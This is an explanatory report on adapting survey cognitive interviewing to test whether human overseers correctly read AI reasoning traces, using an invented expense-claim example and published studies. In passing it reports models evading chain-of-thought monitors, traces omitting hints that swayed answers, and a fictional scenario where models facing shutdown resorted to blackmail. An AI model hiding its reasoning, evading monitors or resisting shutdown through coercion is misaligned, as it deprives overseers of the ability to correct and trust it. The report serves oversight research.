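# Cognitive interviewing as a test of whether human overseers understand model reasoning

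## What overseers read and what cognitive interviewing is

Cognitive interviewing is a method survey researchers use to find out what people take a question to mean, usually when testing a questionnaire before a survey goes out. The interviewer asks someone the question, hears the answer, and then asks them how they understood the wording and how they reached their answer. The same risk of misunderstanding arises whenever someone has to act on a text they did not write.

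People who check AI systems are in that position. Many current AI models produce a step-by-step text before they answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. An overseer (a person who must check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does) may read this text, find it coherent and let the system carry on. If a colleague asks, the overseer says, "I follow the reasoning." The colleague can't rely on the overseer's confidence, because an overseer who had misread the text would say the same thing just as sincerely. Waiting to see how the decision turns out is not much better, since it can turn out badly after an accurate reading or well after a careless one. The colleague needs to know what the overseer took the text to mean and have something to compare it with.

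A cognitive interview is a way to get the overseer's side of that comparison. No published study appears to have applied the full survey method to overseers, so this adaptation is a proposal. The evidence for trying it comes from surveys and from experiments with people reading AI output.

### What overseers see, and who else is reading

How much of a model's reasoning an overseer can read depends on whose model it is. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show the whole trace. The leading commercial models show their customers much less. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought from Claude models. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 provide it only on request. OpenAI also withholds the raw chain of thought from its reasoning models,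 including GPT-6.2 Astra, and provides a summary only on request.

Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, but they are much shorter than the original reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that displayed summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that in one case a tentative recollection became a definite value. An overseer could understand every word of such a summary without learning that the original reasoning was uncertain.

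Overseers also read accounts that a model writes after it has answered, usually because someone asked why it gave that answer. In this report, an explanation is any text or display, other than the trace itself, that someone supplies to show why a model gave its output, so both these accounts and the summaries count. An account written afterwards can leave out reasoning that affected the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models do not acknowledge the influence of reasoning that is present in their traces.

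Automated monitors now do much of the reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags whatever looks suspicious or harmful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations and used language models as the monitors. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions and final outputs.

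That advantage may be shrinking. Gizmodo reported that GPT-6 Astra, a forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra, showed a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade its monitors, though mostly in tests where they were told to try.

All of this concerns machine readers. A monitor's success with a trace is not evidence that a person will understand it correctly, and a person may well have to decide what to do after the monitor raises a flag.

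### Legibility and faithfulness

When an overseer says "I follow the reasoning", they can mean that the sentences made sense or that they now know why the model did what it did. These two claims depend on different properties of the text.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored the legibility of five models' raw traces from 0 to 4 on difficult benchmark questions, using only traces that had led to correct answers. Average scores ranged from about 97% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no trace scored below 2. Traces usually lost points for being repetitive or convoluted.

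Those percentages are very high, but the rater was itself a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they are a model's judgement of what a person could follow. The rater did pass some sensible checks. Its legibility scores fell to half the maximum or lower when the researchers encoded the traces or replaced words with nonsense. However, the scoring rules allow full marks for confused reasoning if a reader can follow it.

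*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that earlier work defined legibility inconsistently. It also raises a case that matters for overseers, in which each step may lead smoothly to the next while the trace skips something critical that only a stronger reader could fill in. Emmons and colleagues handle missing steps with a separate score called coverage, on which the five models averaged between 95% and 99%.

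Faithfulness is how far a trace or explanation reflects what produced the output. In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier experiment of this sort in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hints in only 25% of the cases where they had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Both models are well behind current ones, so these percentages should not be applied to 2026 systems. The more lasting lesson is that a trace can omit something that changed the answer. The unfaithful traces in that experiment were also longer than the faithful ones, so an overseer who takes length as a sign of care could be misled.

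An overseer could read one of those traces correctly and still form a false belief about the model, because the trace omits what decided the answer. Even a faithful trace, one that reflects what the model relied on, may be incorrect, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes. If a model uses the wrong formula and writes it down, the trace is faithful, but an overseer who understands it should reject the answer.

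### Where cognitive interviewing comes from

In their guidelines on cognitive interviewing, Cibelli Hibben and de Jong trace the method to the 1980s, when researchers began applying cognitive psychology to survey methods. That movement, known as CASM (cognitive aspects of survey methodology), drew attention to measurement errors that arise while respondents are working out their answers. To understand these errors, researchers have to study how respondents think, not just read their finished answers. They typically interview a small, deliberately chosen sample to find problems with a question. The results are not usually suitable for estimating how common those problems are.

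Cognitive interviewing is based on a four-stage model of how people answer questions. A respondent has to understand the question (comprehension), remember the relevant facts (recall), turn those facts into an estimate or opinion (judgement), and fit the result to the available answer format (response).

Suppose a health survey asks, "On how many days last week did you eat butter?" The author means dairy butter. One respondent has margarine on toast every morning, calls it butter as many people do, and answers "seven". The only error is in comprehension. The respondent remembered and counted correctly, and no data check would flag seven, because it is an ordinary answer. The researcher finds the error by asking what the respondent counted as butter.

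Such follow-up questions are called probes. The table lists the four stages, each with a sample probe from *Cognitive Interviewing*, a page by the CDC, the US public health agency. The last column gives a proposed counterpart for an overseer who must decide whether an AI agent may pay an invoice.

| Stage | In the butter question | CDC's sample probe | For an overseer (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
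| Comprehension | Deciding what counts as butter | "What do you think this term means?" | Working out what a step in the trace asserts |
| Recall | Remembering last week's meals | "How did you remember that?" | Bringing to mind earlier steps and the payment rules |
| Judgement | Settling on a number of days | "How sure are you about that?" | Deciding whether the steps justify the payment |
| Response | Giving the answer "seven" | "How did you pick an answer to that?" | Approving, rejecting or escalating |

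Besides using probes, interviewers may ask people to think aloud while they work or to restate the text in their own words. All of these techniques are meant to reveal the stages that the answer alone doesn't show.

### Not understanding and misunderstanding

The margarine eater answered without hesitating, which makes the misunderstanding hard to detect. People who don't understand a question tend to notice, and they reread it, ask what it means, or complain. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn that a confusing question can lead survey interviewers to clarify it in different ways or reword it on the spot, which damages the data but leaves the problem visible.

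Someone who misunderstands has still settled on a meaning, and it works well enough for them to give an answer. They would need to think of another reading to notice the mistake, and nothing prompts them to look for one.

The same can happen with a trace. Suppose the invoice agent writes, "The supplier should be verified by now, so the payment can go out." An overseer reads this as a report that somebody checked the supplier, but it expresses only an expectation. The sentence is short, grammatical and legible, and the overseer passes over it in a second or two. The overseer's interpretation is a misreading, meaning one that conflicts with the correct reading whether or not the overseer notices any difficulty. If asked "Was the reasoning clear?", the overseer would honestly say yes. A request to describe what the agent knew about the supplier would have a fair chance of getting the answer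 "it had checked them", which would reveal the error.

There is some evidence that people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil had people draw diagrams to explain everyday objects. The participants systematically overestimated how well they understood the objects, compared with what they could explain. This evidence applies only by analogy, because failing to explain an object is a gap in knowledge, whereas the overseer in the invoice case holds a definite false belief about a sentence. Still, the experiments give a reason to be wary of treating a feeling of understanding as a measurement of it.

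Speith and colleagues would replace the feeling with abilities that a researcher can observe. They group these into six clusters: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Which abilities matter depends on the person's task. In their example, a rejected job applicant needs to understand a single output of a hiring system, while the manager responsible for the decision may need to know how the system uses information about applicants in general. The invoice overseer has to recognise what a sentence means before using the other abilities. Recognising sounds like the easiest of the six, which is perhaps why studies could neglect it.

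### When a model wrote the text

A survey pretest looks for faults in the question. If several respondents count margarine as butter, the researcher rewrites the question and tests it again. An oversight study cannot assume that the text is at fault when an overseer misunderstands it.

Sometimes the text is at fault. "Should be verified by now" is loosely worded, and a summary may have dropped a doubt that the trace contained. The remedy is then a better display or summariser. In other cases the text is clear, but the overseer skimmed it or lacked the accounting knowledge to see what it implied, so the training or the time allowed needs to change. In still other cases the overseer reads a clear trace correctly, but something absent from the trace produced the output. The fault then lies with the model, and improving the overseer's reading will not reveal it. An interviewer cannot tell these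 cases apart just from hearing that the overseer got the wrong idea. They also need a record of the correct reading, made before the interview, and separate evidence about whether the trace is faithful.

The correct reading of a model's reasoning is harder to establish than that of a survey question. The person who wrote a survey question can explain what they meant by "butter", but a model asked what it meant gives another explanation with the same weaknesses as any other. OpenAI tried something similar, asking models follow-up questions such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. Monitors improved more when they could read the new reasoning that the follow-up produced than when they saw only the reply. OpenAI interpreted this as a sign that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users.

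### Human oversight in EU law

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, as appropriate and proportionate, "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The same paragraph covers the ability to disregard or reverse an output and awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces.

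Article 14 contains no test of whether people interpret a system correctly. Speith and colleagues objected that the earlier draft appealed to sufficient understanding but ignored how much the requirement varies from one use to another. Interviews could be one way for a provider to show that overseers interpret a system correctly, though Article 14 does not require interviews.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product legislation in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply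 by 2 August 2030 in any case.

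## Establishing the correct reading before the interview

The interviewer's own reading of the trace is an unreliable standard for judging an overseer's account, because the interviewer has read the same sentences with much the same habits. If both misread the trace in the same way, they will agree, and the transcript will look like evidence of understanding. Adding more readers may not help. In an experiment described below, for each of 25 questions about model traces, at least half of 80 readers gave the same answer, and most of those popular answers were wrong.

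The study team should write its answer key, the record of the correct reading, before the first interview. Participants can be persuasive, and a researcher who writes the key afterwards may lean towards the reading most of them gave. If an interview exposes a mistake in the key, the team can correct it, log the change and recode the earlier interviews.

### An invented expense claim

The example that follows is invented, numbers included, and later sections return to it. A company uses an AI model to assess expense claims, and a human overseer releases each payment. An employee claims 480 dollars. The model approves the claim after writing this trace:

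1. "The claim is for 480 dollars, which is under the 500-dollar limit."
2. "There is no receipt."
3. "A manager's note explains that the purchase was for a client visit, so I can excuse the missing receipt."
4. "Approve the claim."

Company rules allow payment without a receipt only if a manager has confirmed the amount.

A researcher gives the model the claim file and the first three steps, lets it continue to a decision, and repeats this 400 times. The model approves the claim in 90% of the runs. When the researcher deletes the step about the note, approval falls to 20%. When the researcher restores that step and deletes the one about the limit, approval is 88%. The 20% and 88% figures count only runs in which the model did not raise the deleted point again.

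A reader could easily misread the trace as showing that the expense was approved because it was under the limit. The trace mentions the limit first and gives figures for it, what it says about the limit is true, and people expect this sort of reason for an expense decision.

### Three layers of a correct reading

The proposed key separates three things that an overseer can get right or wrong independently. A single "correct reading" of this trace would combine them.

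| Layer | Question | Correct reading of the expense claim | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What does the text assert? | The claim is under the limit and has no receipt. A note explains the purpose of the purchase. Nothing in the trace shows that a manager confirmed the amount. | Careful readers working separately |
| Influence | Which parts of the text affected the output? | The step about the note had a large effect. The step about the limit had little or none. | Experiments on the model |
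| Decision | What should the overseer do? | Hold the payment until a manager confirms the amount. | The company's rules and the claim file |

Suppose an overseer recounts every step accurately and says the claim passed because it was under the limit, but holds the payment anyway because her training stressed the receipt rule. She is right on meaning and decision but wrong on influence. A study that recorded only her decision would miss this error, and she might do worse on a later claim where a note excuses a different problem that no rule she knows covers.

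A colleague might see that the note was decisive but misremember it as "the manager approved the 480 dollars". He would understand the note's influence but not its meaning, and would release the payment. A new employee could understand both and still release it because they did not know the rule about amounts.

For the meaning layer, two people who will not conduct the interviews can separately restate every step, marking what it presents as fact, what it presents as expectation and what it leaves open. If they disagree because the sentence supports both readings, the key should accept both. For example, "I can excuse the missing receipt" could mean that the rules permit the model to excuse it or only that the model is willing to.

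Someone responsible for the payment process should write the decision layer from the rules and the file, without relying on the model's reasoning. That entry should also list acceptable alternatives, such as returning the claim to the employee.

The influence layer is different because reading the trace is a poor way to establish it. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, showed mathematical traces to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked which steps the model that wrote them could have done without. Half of the steps were removable, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini reached at most 60%, while simple classifiers using the writing model's internal activations reached 80% or more. The labels came partly from those same internals, which may widen the gap, but Gemini, a strong reader with the full text, still did little better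 than guessing. A researcher who fills in this layer by reading the trace closely has no good reason to expect better.

### Removing one step and regenerating the next

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, built an influence key by deleting sentences and then tested people against it. They treated each sentence of a trace as a step. To find out whether a target step *t* depended on an earlier candidate step *c*, they gave the model the question *q* and every step before *t*, and let it write the next one. Then they did the same with *c* missing. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the target depended on the candidate:

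c → t if and only if M(q, steps before t) ≉ M(q, steps before t, without c)

Here M(…) is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". The candidate cannot be the sentence immediately before the target, because if that sentence is removed, the model will just write it again.

The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word or word fragment, so that only the deletion could change the result. A separate language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted pairs rated 2 or lower as different and pairs rated 8 or higher as equivalent, and excluded the rest. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

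The traces came from two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 grade-school maths problems. The researchers chose easy problems so that the arithmetic would not hinder participants, and both models solved all of them. The researchers then made 50 multiple-choice questions from the traces. Each question showed the trace up to a target step and marked four earlier steps, only one of which would change the target if removed. As a hint, participants also saw the opening words of the sentence the model wrote when that step was removed.

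Eighty people each answered all 50 questions. All had English as a first language and at least a bachelor's degree. They averaged 29.0% correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a background in science or technology nor familiarity with reasoning traces made a detectable difference. They spent an average of 52 seconds per question, and taking longer did not help.

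Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. Levy and colleagues take this as a sign that the gap persists across models. However, the Qwen3-32B score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that participants were consistently applying some rule of thumb that led them away from the answer key.

Agreement among readers did not reliably indicate the correct answer either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of these majority answers as 42%, but its body gives 40%. Only 40%, or ten correct answers, is possible with 25 questions. Guessing would produce about six, so the majority did somewhat better than chance but was still wrong on 15 questions.

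### Whether the deletion key measures understanding

One of the published questions suggests what the rule of thumb may have been. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four candidates restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and a reader looking for the source of the target would naturally choose it. The correct answer in the key is instead "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

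A plausible explanation is that deleting the restatement took no information from the model, which still had the original problem in its context, while deleting the remark about going step by step changed what kind of sentence came next. The answer key is correct by the study's definition, but someone who chose the restatement has not misunderstood anything about James or his sprints.

A question about the price of 16 glasses is even stranger. The target is "Wait, is that right?" and the crucial step is "Okay, let's see.", which opens the trace seventeen sentences earlier. The most popular choice was the step that calculates the discounted price, which a person might want to double-check.

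Temperature 0 probably makes this worse. If a model is almost evenly split between two next sentences, a tiny disturbance can switch its output from one to the other, and the test records the same dependency as it would if the target sentence had become impossible. Repeated runs at an ordinary temperature would distinguish a weak effect from a strong one.

In other questions, the correct answer matches the content more closely. In one, the model multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four, and the crucial step is "Seattle has 20 sheep." Most participants instead chose the sentence giving the multiplier, which the calculation also needs. In another, the crucial step announces a calculation that the target step carries out, and most participants answered correctly.

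The study is good evidence that people cannot tell which deletion will change a model's next sentence. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand traces, because a low score may partly reflect the models' sensitivity to wording. An overseer also rarely needs to know what the next sentence would have been. In the expense case, the overseer needs to know what the approval depended on, and finding that out requires measuring the output.

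### Measuring the change in the final answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changed the probability that a model would reach its final answer. They borrowed a quantity from reinforcement learning called advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The step being examined is *a*, and *s* is the question and the steps before it. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues freely from *s*. Q(s, a) is that probability if it continues from *s* with *a* already in place. The researchers estimated both by letting the model continue 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the same answer.

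Their leading example comes from a competition geometry problem. The model writes "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and later "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both sentences look like routine self-checking, but only the later one changed the probability of the final answer. It led the model to find a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

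Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points in either direction. Such steps are rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in one set of traces from the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers then asked AI judges to find them from the text alone. Even a perfect judge could not get full marks because the measurements contain noise, so the researchers calculated the highest score that the noise allowed. The best judge reached about a ninth of that score on one set of problems and a sixth on another. Models trained for the task reached about half of it on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in the right one.

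This study tested models, not people, so it provides no accuracy figure for overseers. The traces also came from small models doing mathematics. The study adds to the key a way to measure influence on the result, and it gives further reason not to let an AI judge fill in the influence layer by reading the traces.

The same subtraction works for a yes-or-no decision. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied it to a model deciding whether to interview job applicants, a task close to the expense case. They grouped similar sentences from many traces and calculated the average change in the probability of "yes" after a sentence of each kind. Sentences describing an applicant as overqualified pushed the model towards "no". Sentences about things unrelated to the job, such as "They're bilingual in English and Spanish", often did too. Most readers would count that remark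 in the applicant's favour, so the influence layer should record the direction of an effect as well as its size.

### Predictable steps and repeated steps

Advantage could mislead an overseer study because it compares a step with what the model would have written on average, and that average includes the same step. Du and colleagues describe a strong model evaluating a logical expression, which reaches the correct answer from any point in its trace. A step that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model was going to work it out anyway. *Thought Anchors* (2025) had earlier made a similar distinction between sentences that start a calculation and sentences that carry out a necessary calculation already determined by what came before.

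The expense claim shows how much this can matter. Suppose that after the first two steps the model brings up the manager's note in 95% of runs, and that it approves 90% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Before the step about the note, the probability of approval is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865

The step raises this to 0.90, so its advantage is only 0.035. It would not count as consequential under the ten-point threshold, even though the approval depends on it.

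Du and colleagues also derive a version that compares the step only with the alternatives to it:

leave-one-out advantage = A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes that step at that point. For the note this gives 0.035 / 0.05 = 0.70, the full drop from 90% to 20%. They did not try this version in experiments, because it is hard to decide when another sentence is different enough to count as an alternative. For an overseer's key it is still the better question. Advantage locates the points where the model changed course, whereas an overseer wants to know what the decision rested on.

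Deletion answers that question more directly, but it can miss a step that has a duplicate. If the trace mentioned the manager's note twice, deleting either mention might do nothing, and a careless team would conclude that the note was irrelevant. To address this, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step in two ways. They change the numbers in the step while leaving the earlier steps intact, which shows whether the model needs the step. Then they repeat the comparison with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, which shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer without support from those earlier steps. The score is the average size of the two effects.

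Many steps fail both tests. Over 30% of the steps that the large model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a standard maths benchmark scored 0.005 or less, so they had almost no effect on the answer. For the expense claim, deleting each mention of the note separately, and then all of them together, would be a simpler precaution and would be enough.

A model can also restore an idea after a researcher deletes it from the trace. Macar and colleagues found that this happened often, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed away and only then measured the effect. They used this method on a fictional scenario in which four open-weight models, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and their absence barely changed the decision. Sentences that laid out the plan affected it more. An overseer who took the survival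 sentence as the motive would have understood its meaning but misjudged its influence. The researchers present the survival sentences' small effect as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part in such behaviour.

Replacing a sentence with a handwritten one is not a safe alternative to deleting it. In the same experiments, handwritten insertions had small, unstable effects, while insertions the model generated at that point in the trace had larger, more consistent ones.

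Deleting the first step from the trace also leaves the claim file unchanged, so the file still contains the 480-dollar amount and the 500-dollar limit. The 88% figure therefore shows that the sentence about the limit had little effect, but not whether the amount mattered. The model might well have refused a claim for 520 dollars. To find out, the researcher would have to change the amount in the file and run the model again. Researchers obtain the correct answers in the same way for prediction tests, in which readers forecast what a model will do on a changed input.

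An overseer who gives the limit as the reason for the approval has misread the model's reasoning, because in the runs without the note the model approved the claim only 20% of the time, even though the claim was still under the limit. Saying "it would have been refused above 500" is not a misreading, because it does not contradict the key.

### Sampling noise

These percentages are estimates from repeated runs, and small differences between them may be due to chance. According to Du and colleagues, comparing two points with 50 runs each will reliably detect a change of about 28 percentage points when the probability is near one half. Detecting a change of ten percentage points takes about 392 runs at each point.

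With 400 runs for each version of the expense trace, the fall from 90% to 20% is far too large to be noise, but the difference between 90% and 88% could be. That difference has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the true effect of deleting the limit step could be zero or a drop of about six points. The key should record it as "no effect larger than about six points", because the data don't support the stronger claim of "no effect".

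A team that tests hundreds of steps in a long trace will also find some large differences by chance. Du and colleagues tested this by splitting their runs into two halves. When they compared pairs of neighbouring steps, only 10% to 36% of the steps flagged in one half replicated in the other. A method that pooled runs across stretches of the trace where the probability stayed level raised this to 97% to 99%. A four-step trace has no such stretches, so the team needs more runs and should confirm any important effect with a fresh set.

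In an overseer study, it also helps to limit questions about influence to steps whose effect is clearly large or clearly small. Nikankin and colleagues, who regard importance as a matter of degree, similarly labelled only the steps at the two extremes.

### When there is no key for influence

All of these methods require someone to stop a model partway through its trace, alter the text and let it continue. Researchers can do this with open-weight models, which is why Levy and colleagues used them and could not say whether their results extend to Claude or ChatGPT. For a commercial model that hides its raw trace, only the developer can run the experiment. Editing a summary of the trace is no substitute, because the summary's sentences played no part in producing the answer.

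A properly run experiment sometimes shows that no step mattered. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a remark that an expert held a certain view. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the remark and 15% with it, because the remark had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. For such a trace, the key can still record that no single step decided the output, and an overseer who confidently names one is mistaken, even if the choice looks sensible.

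In other cases the influence is real but isn't located in any one step. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint about a professor's opinion had swayed a model, though the model never mentioned it. They moved increasingly long portions of each trace into a prompt without the hint and checked how the answers changed. The model's tendency to give the hinted answer usually grew gradually over the whole trace, so a question such as "Which step made the difference?" would have no correct answer in such cases.

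Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main limitation of resampling. Predictable steps take the most computation to test because the model rarely leaves them out. If it leaves out the manager's note in only one run in twenty, collecting 400 runs without the note takes about 8,000 attempts, and that tests only one sentence in a four-step trace. A team will be able to produce an influence key for a small set of chosen traces, but not for everything an overseer reads in a week.

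Without an influence key, the team can still interview people about meaning and decision, but it should leave the influence entry blank rather than score anyone against a guess. For such a trace, "I can't tell from this which reason counted" is the best answer an overseer can give, and the coding scheme needs a way to mark it as correct.

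## What ratings, quizzes and prediction tests show about readers

Interviewing is slow, so a study team that already has an answer key might prefer to test its overseers. Researchers who study how people read AI output use several quicker measures. They ask readers to rate their own understanding, answer comprehension questions, predict what the model will do, or review flawed work to see whether they catch the errors. This section covers the measures roughly from weakest to strongest, starting with the one that a confident misreader can pass most easily. Most participants in these studies were students or people paid to take part online, so the results may not apply to working overseers.

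### Ratings of felt understanding

On a rating scale, readers mark how far they agree with a statement. In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) offer a seven-item scale for measuring how satisfied users are with explanations of AI systems. One item reads "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works", and others cover whether the explanation seems complete and detailed enough. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand, and they warn that a satisfied user's understanding may be flawed.

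Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked 100 paid participants recruited through Prolific to rate reasoning traces. Everyone saw the same five questions about which events in a passage overlapped in time, each with an answer and one of four versions of the reasoning. Each version was read by 25 people. One group read raw traces from DeepSeek R1. A second read summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a third read the same model's explanations of them. The fourth read short traces that a rule-based program had assembled, which named the type of overlap and the relevant fact.

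| Statement (5 = strongest agreement) | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning the model followed | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| It helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |

The paper labels these figures medians, though values such as 3.46 look more like means. The same three researchers report the ratings again in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), so the two papers together contain only one study of readers.

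Participants found the raw traces more mentally demanding than the summaries, rating them 4.65 out of 5 against 2.87. But the second row of the table gives reason to doubt that such ratings are evidence of understanding. Participants gave the highest score for understanding why the model reached its conclusion to reasoning that no language model had produced. In the third row, people who read a summary were surer that nothing was missing than people who read the whole trace, even though GPT-4o-mini had been instructed to cut each trace to under 100 words. The summary readers had never seen the original, so they couldn't know what was left out.

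A clarity rating measures how a text felt to read. It can help researchers choose between two displays when the reader's comfort matters. It doesn't measure whether the reader could correctly say what the text meant, much less whether the text was faithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people found responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones when they saw them in isolation, which is how overseers usually see explanations.

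### Comprehension questions

Comprehension questions have right answers, so confidence alone isn't enough to answer them correctly. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used such questions in *RETRACE* to test a system that turns long reasoning traces into interactive displays. The displays group the steps into phases, such as a first solution and later checking, and show a short summary of each. Eighteen people each read three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one as plain text and one in each of two displays.

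Participants answered nine questions about every trace. Six concerned its content:

- what the model's main strategy was
- at which step the model became confident of its answer
- whether the model checked its work
- how it did so
- what percentage of the reasoning went on checking
- which steps, if any, were unnecessary

The remaining three questions asked whether the final answer was correct, how confident the participant was in that judgement, and how logically sound the reasoning seemed. The questions about confidence and soundness are again ratings, and the one about correctness concerns the quality of the answer more than the meaning of the trace.

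People wrote better summaries of the strategy with the displays than with plain text. Two researchers, who did not know which version a participant had used, gave the summaries a median of 1.5 points out of 2 for the displays and 1 for plain text. On the percentage question, readers of the plain text were typically off by 14.6 percentage points, and users of the displays by 0.3. However, the displays showed the percentage, so a participant could copy it without having understood any of the checking. The figure also depended on how another AI model had labelled the steps.

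On the question about confidence, thirteen people found the right step with one display, eight with the other and eleven with plain text. Four people using the displays chose a much earlier step than expected. One participant remarked that the model had already solved the problem by the end of the second phase. That is a reasonable reading, since most of the trace is rechecking that comes after that point, but without the remark the answer would look like a misreading.

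Quiz questions can also point readers to something they missed. In the invented expense claim, a manager's note explains a purchase but does not confirm the amount. An overseer who missed this distinction might release the payment. But if he is asked "Did the manager confirm the amount?", he will probably go back to the trace, see that nothing there shows it, and answer correctly. His score would then include something he understood only because of the question. A vaguer question, such as "What did the manager's note say?", gives less away, but then somebody has to judge whether his answer is close enough.

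### Prediction tests

A prediction test compares the reader's forecast for a new or changed input with what the model does. The test is harder to pass by copying from the text, because the text doesn't contain the answer.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) takes the basic task from a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim and describes a refinement that Hase and Bansal published in 2020. Hase and Bansal had people make predictions before they saw any explanations and again afterwards, so that the change in accuracy could be attributed to the explanations. Without the first round, a good score may only mean that the model behaves as common sense would suggest. They found no clear sign that every kind of explanation helped, and no significant gain from combining several kinds.

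Mindlin and colleagues used the before-and-after design with a program that predicts whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year from details such as age and occupation. Their test had three phases:

1. Participants made predictions for ten people without any help.
2. Over ten rounds, they guessed the program's prediction for a person, saw the actual prediction with explanations, and then made a prediction for a slightly altered version of that person.
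3. They returned to the original ten people and predicted what the program would say about each, again without help.

One group received all the explanations in a written report, while the other chose questions in a chat window, such as which details mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed. The groups had similar scores at the start, but the chat group scored higher in the final phase (p = 0.004, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the program, so ratings alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

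Participants' opinions of individual explanations were no more reliable. In the chat group, the best predictors made particular use of explanations showing what happens when one detail changes, but both they and the worst predictors rated these explanations the least useful.

The researchers in this study added a detail called "Work Life Balance", filled it with random values, and made sure that the explanations always ranked it as the least important. They then removed participants who gave it as a reason for their final predictions. This was a sensible check on attention, but it excluded people who had stated exactly what they wrongly believed, which is useful evidence about misreadings. After this and other exclusions, 107 of the 200 recruits remained in the analysis, so the scores describe the more careful half of the recruits.

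Applying the method to reasoning traces takes some care. An income classifier works from a short list of details, but a language model may respond differently each time it sees the same case. The correct answer is then how often the model gives each response, so the researcher has to run the model repeatedly on every changed input. In a similar but narrower test, Levy and colleagues had readers pick the sentence whose removal would change the model's next sentence. Their experiment shows that results depend heavily on what people are asked to predict.

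The choice of cases matters just as much. Suppose one overseer thinks the expense claim passed because it was under the 500-dollar limit, while another correctly thinks it passed because of the manager's note. Both will predict approval for a 300-dollar claim with a similar note and no receipt, so that case doesn't distinguish the two readings. A 480-dollar claim with no note and no receipt does, because the first overseer should predict approval and the second refusal. The team has to anticipate likely misreadings to write such cases, so a prediction test cannot separate readings that nobody thought of.

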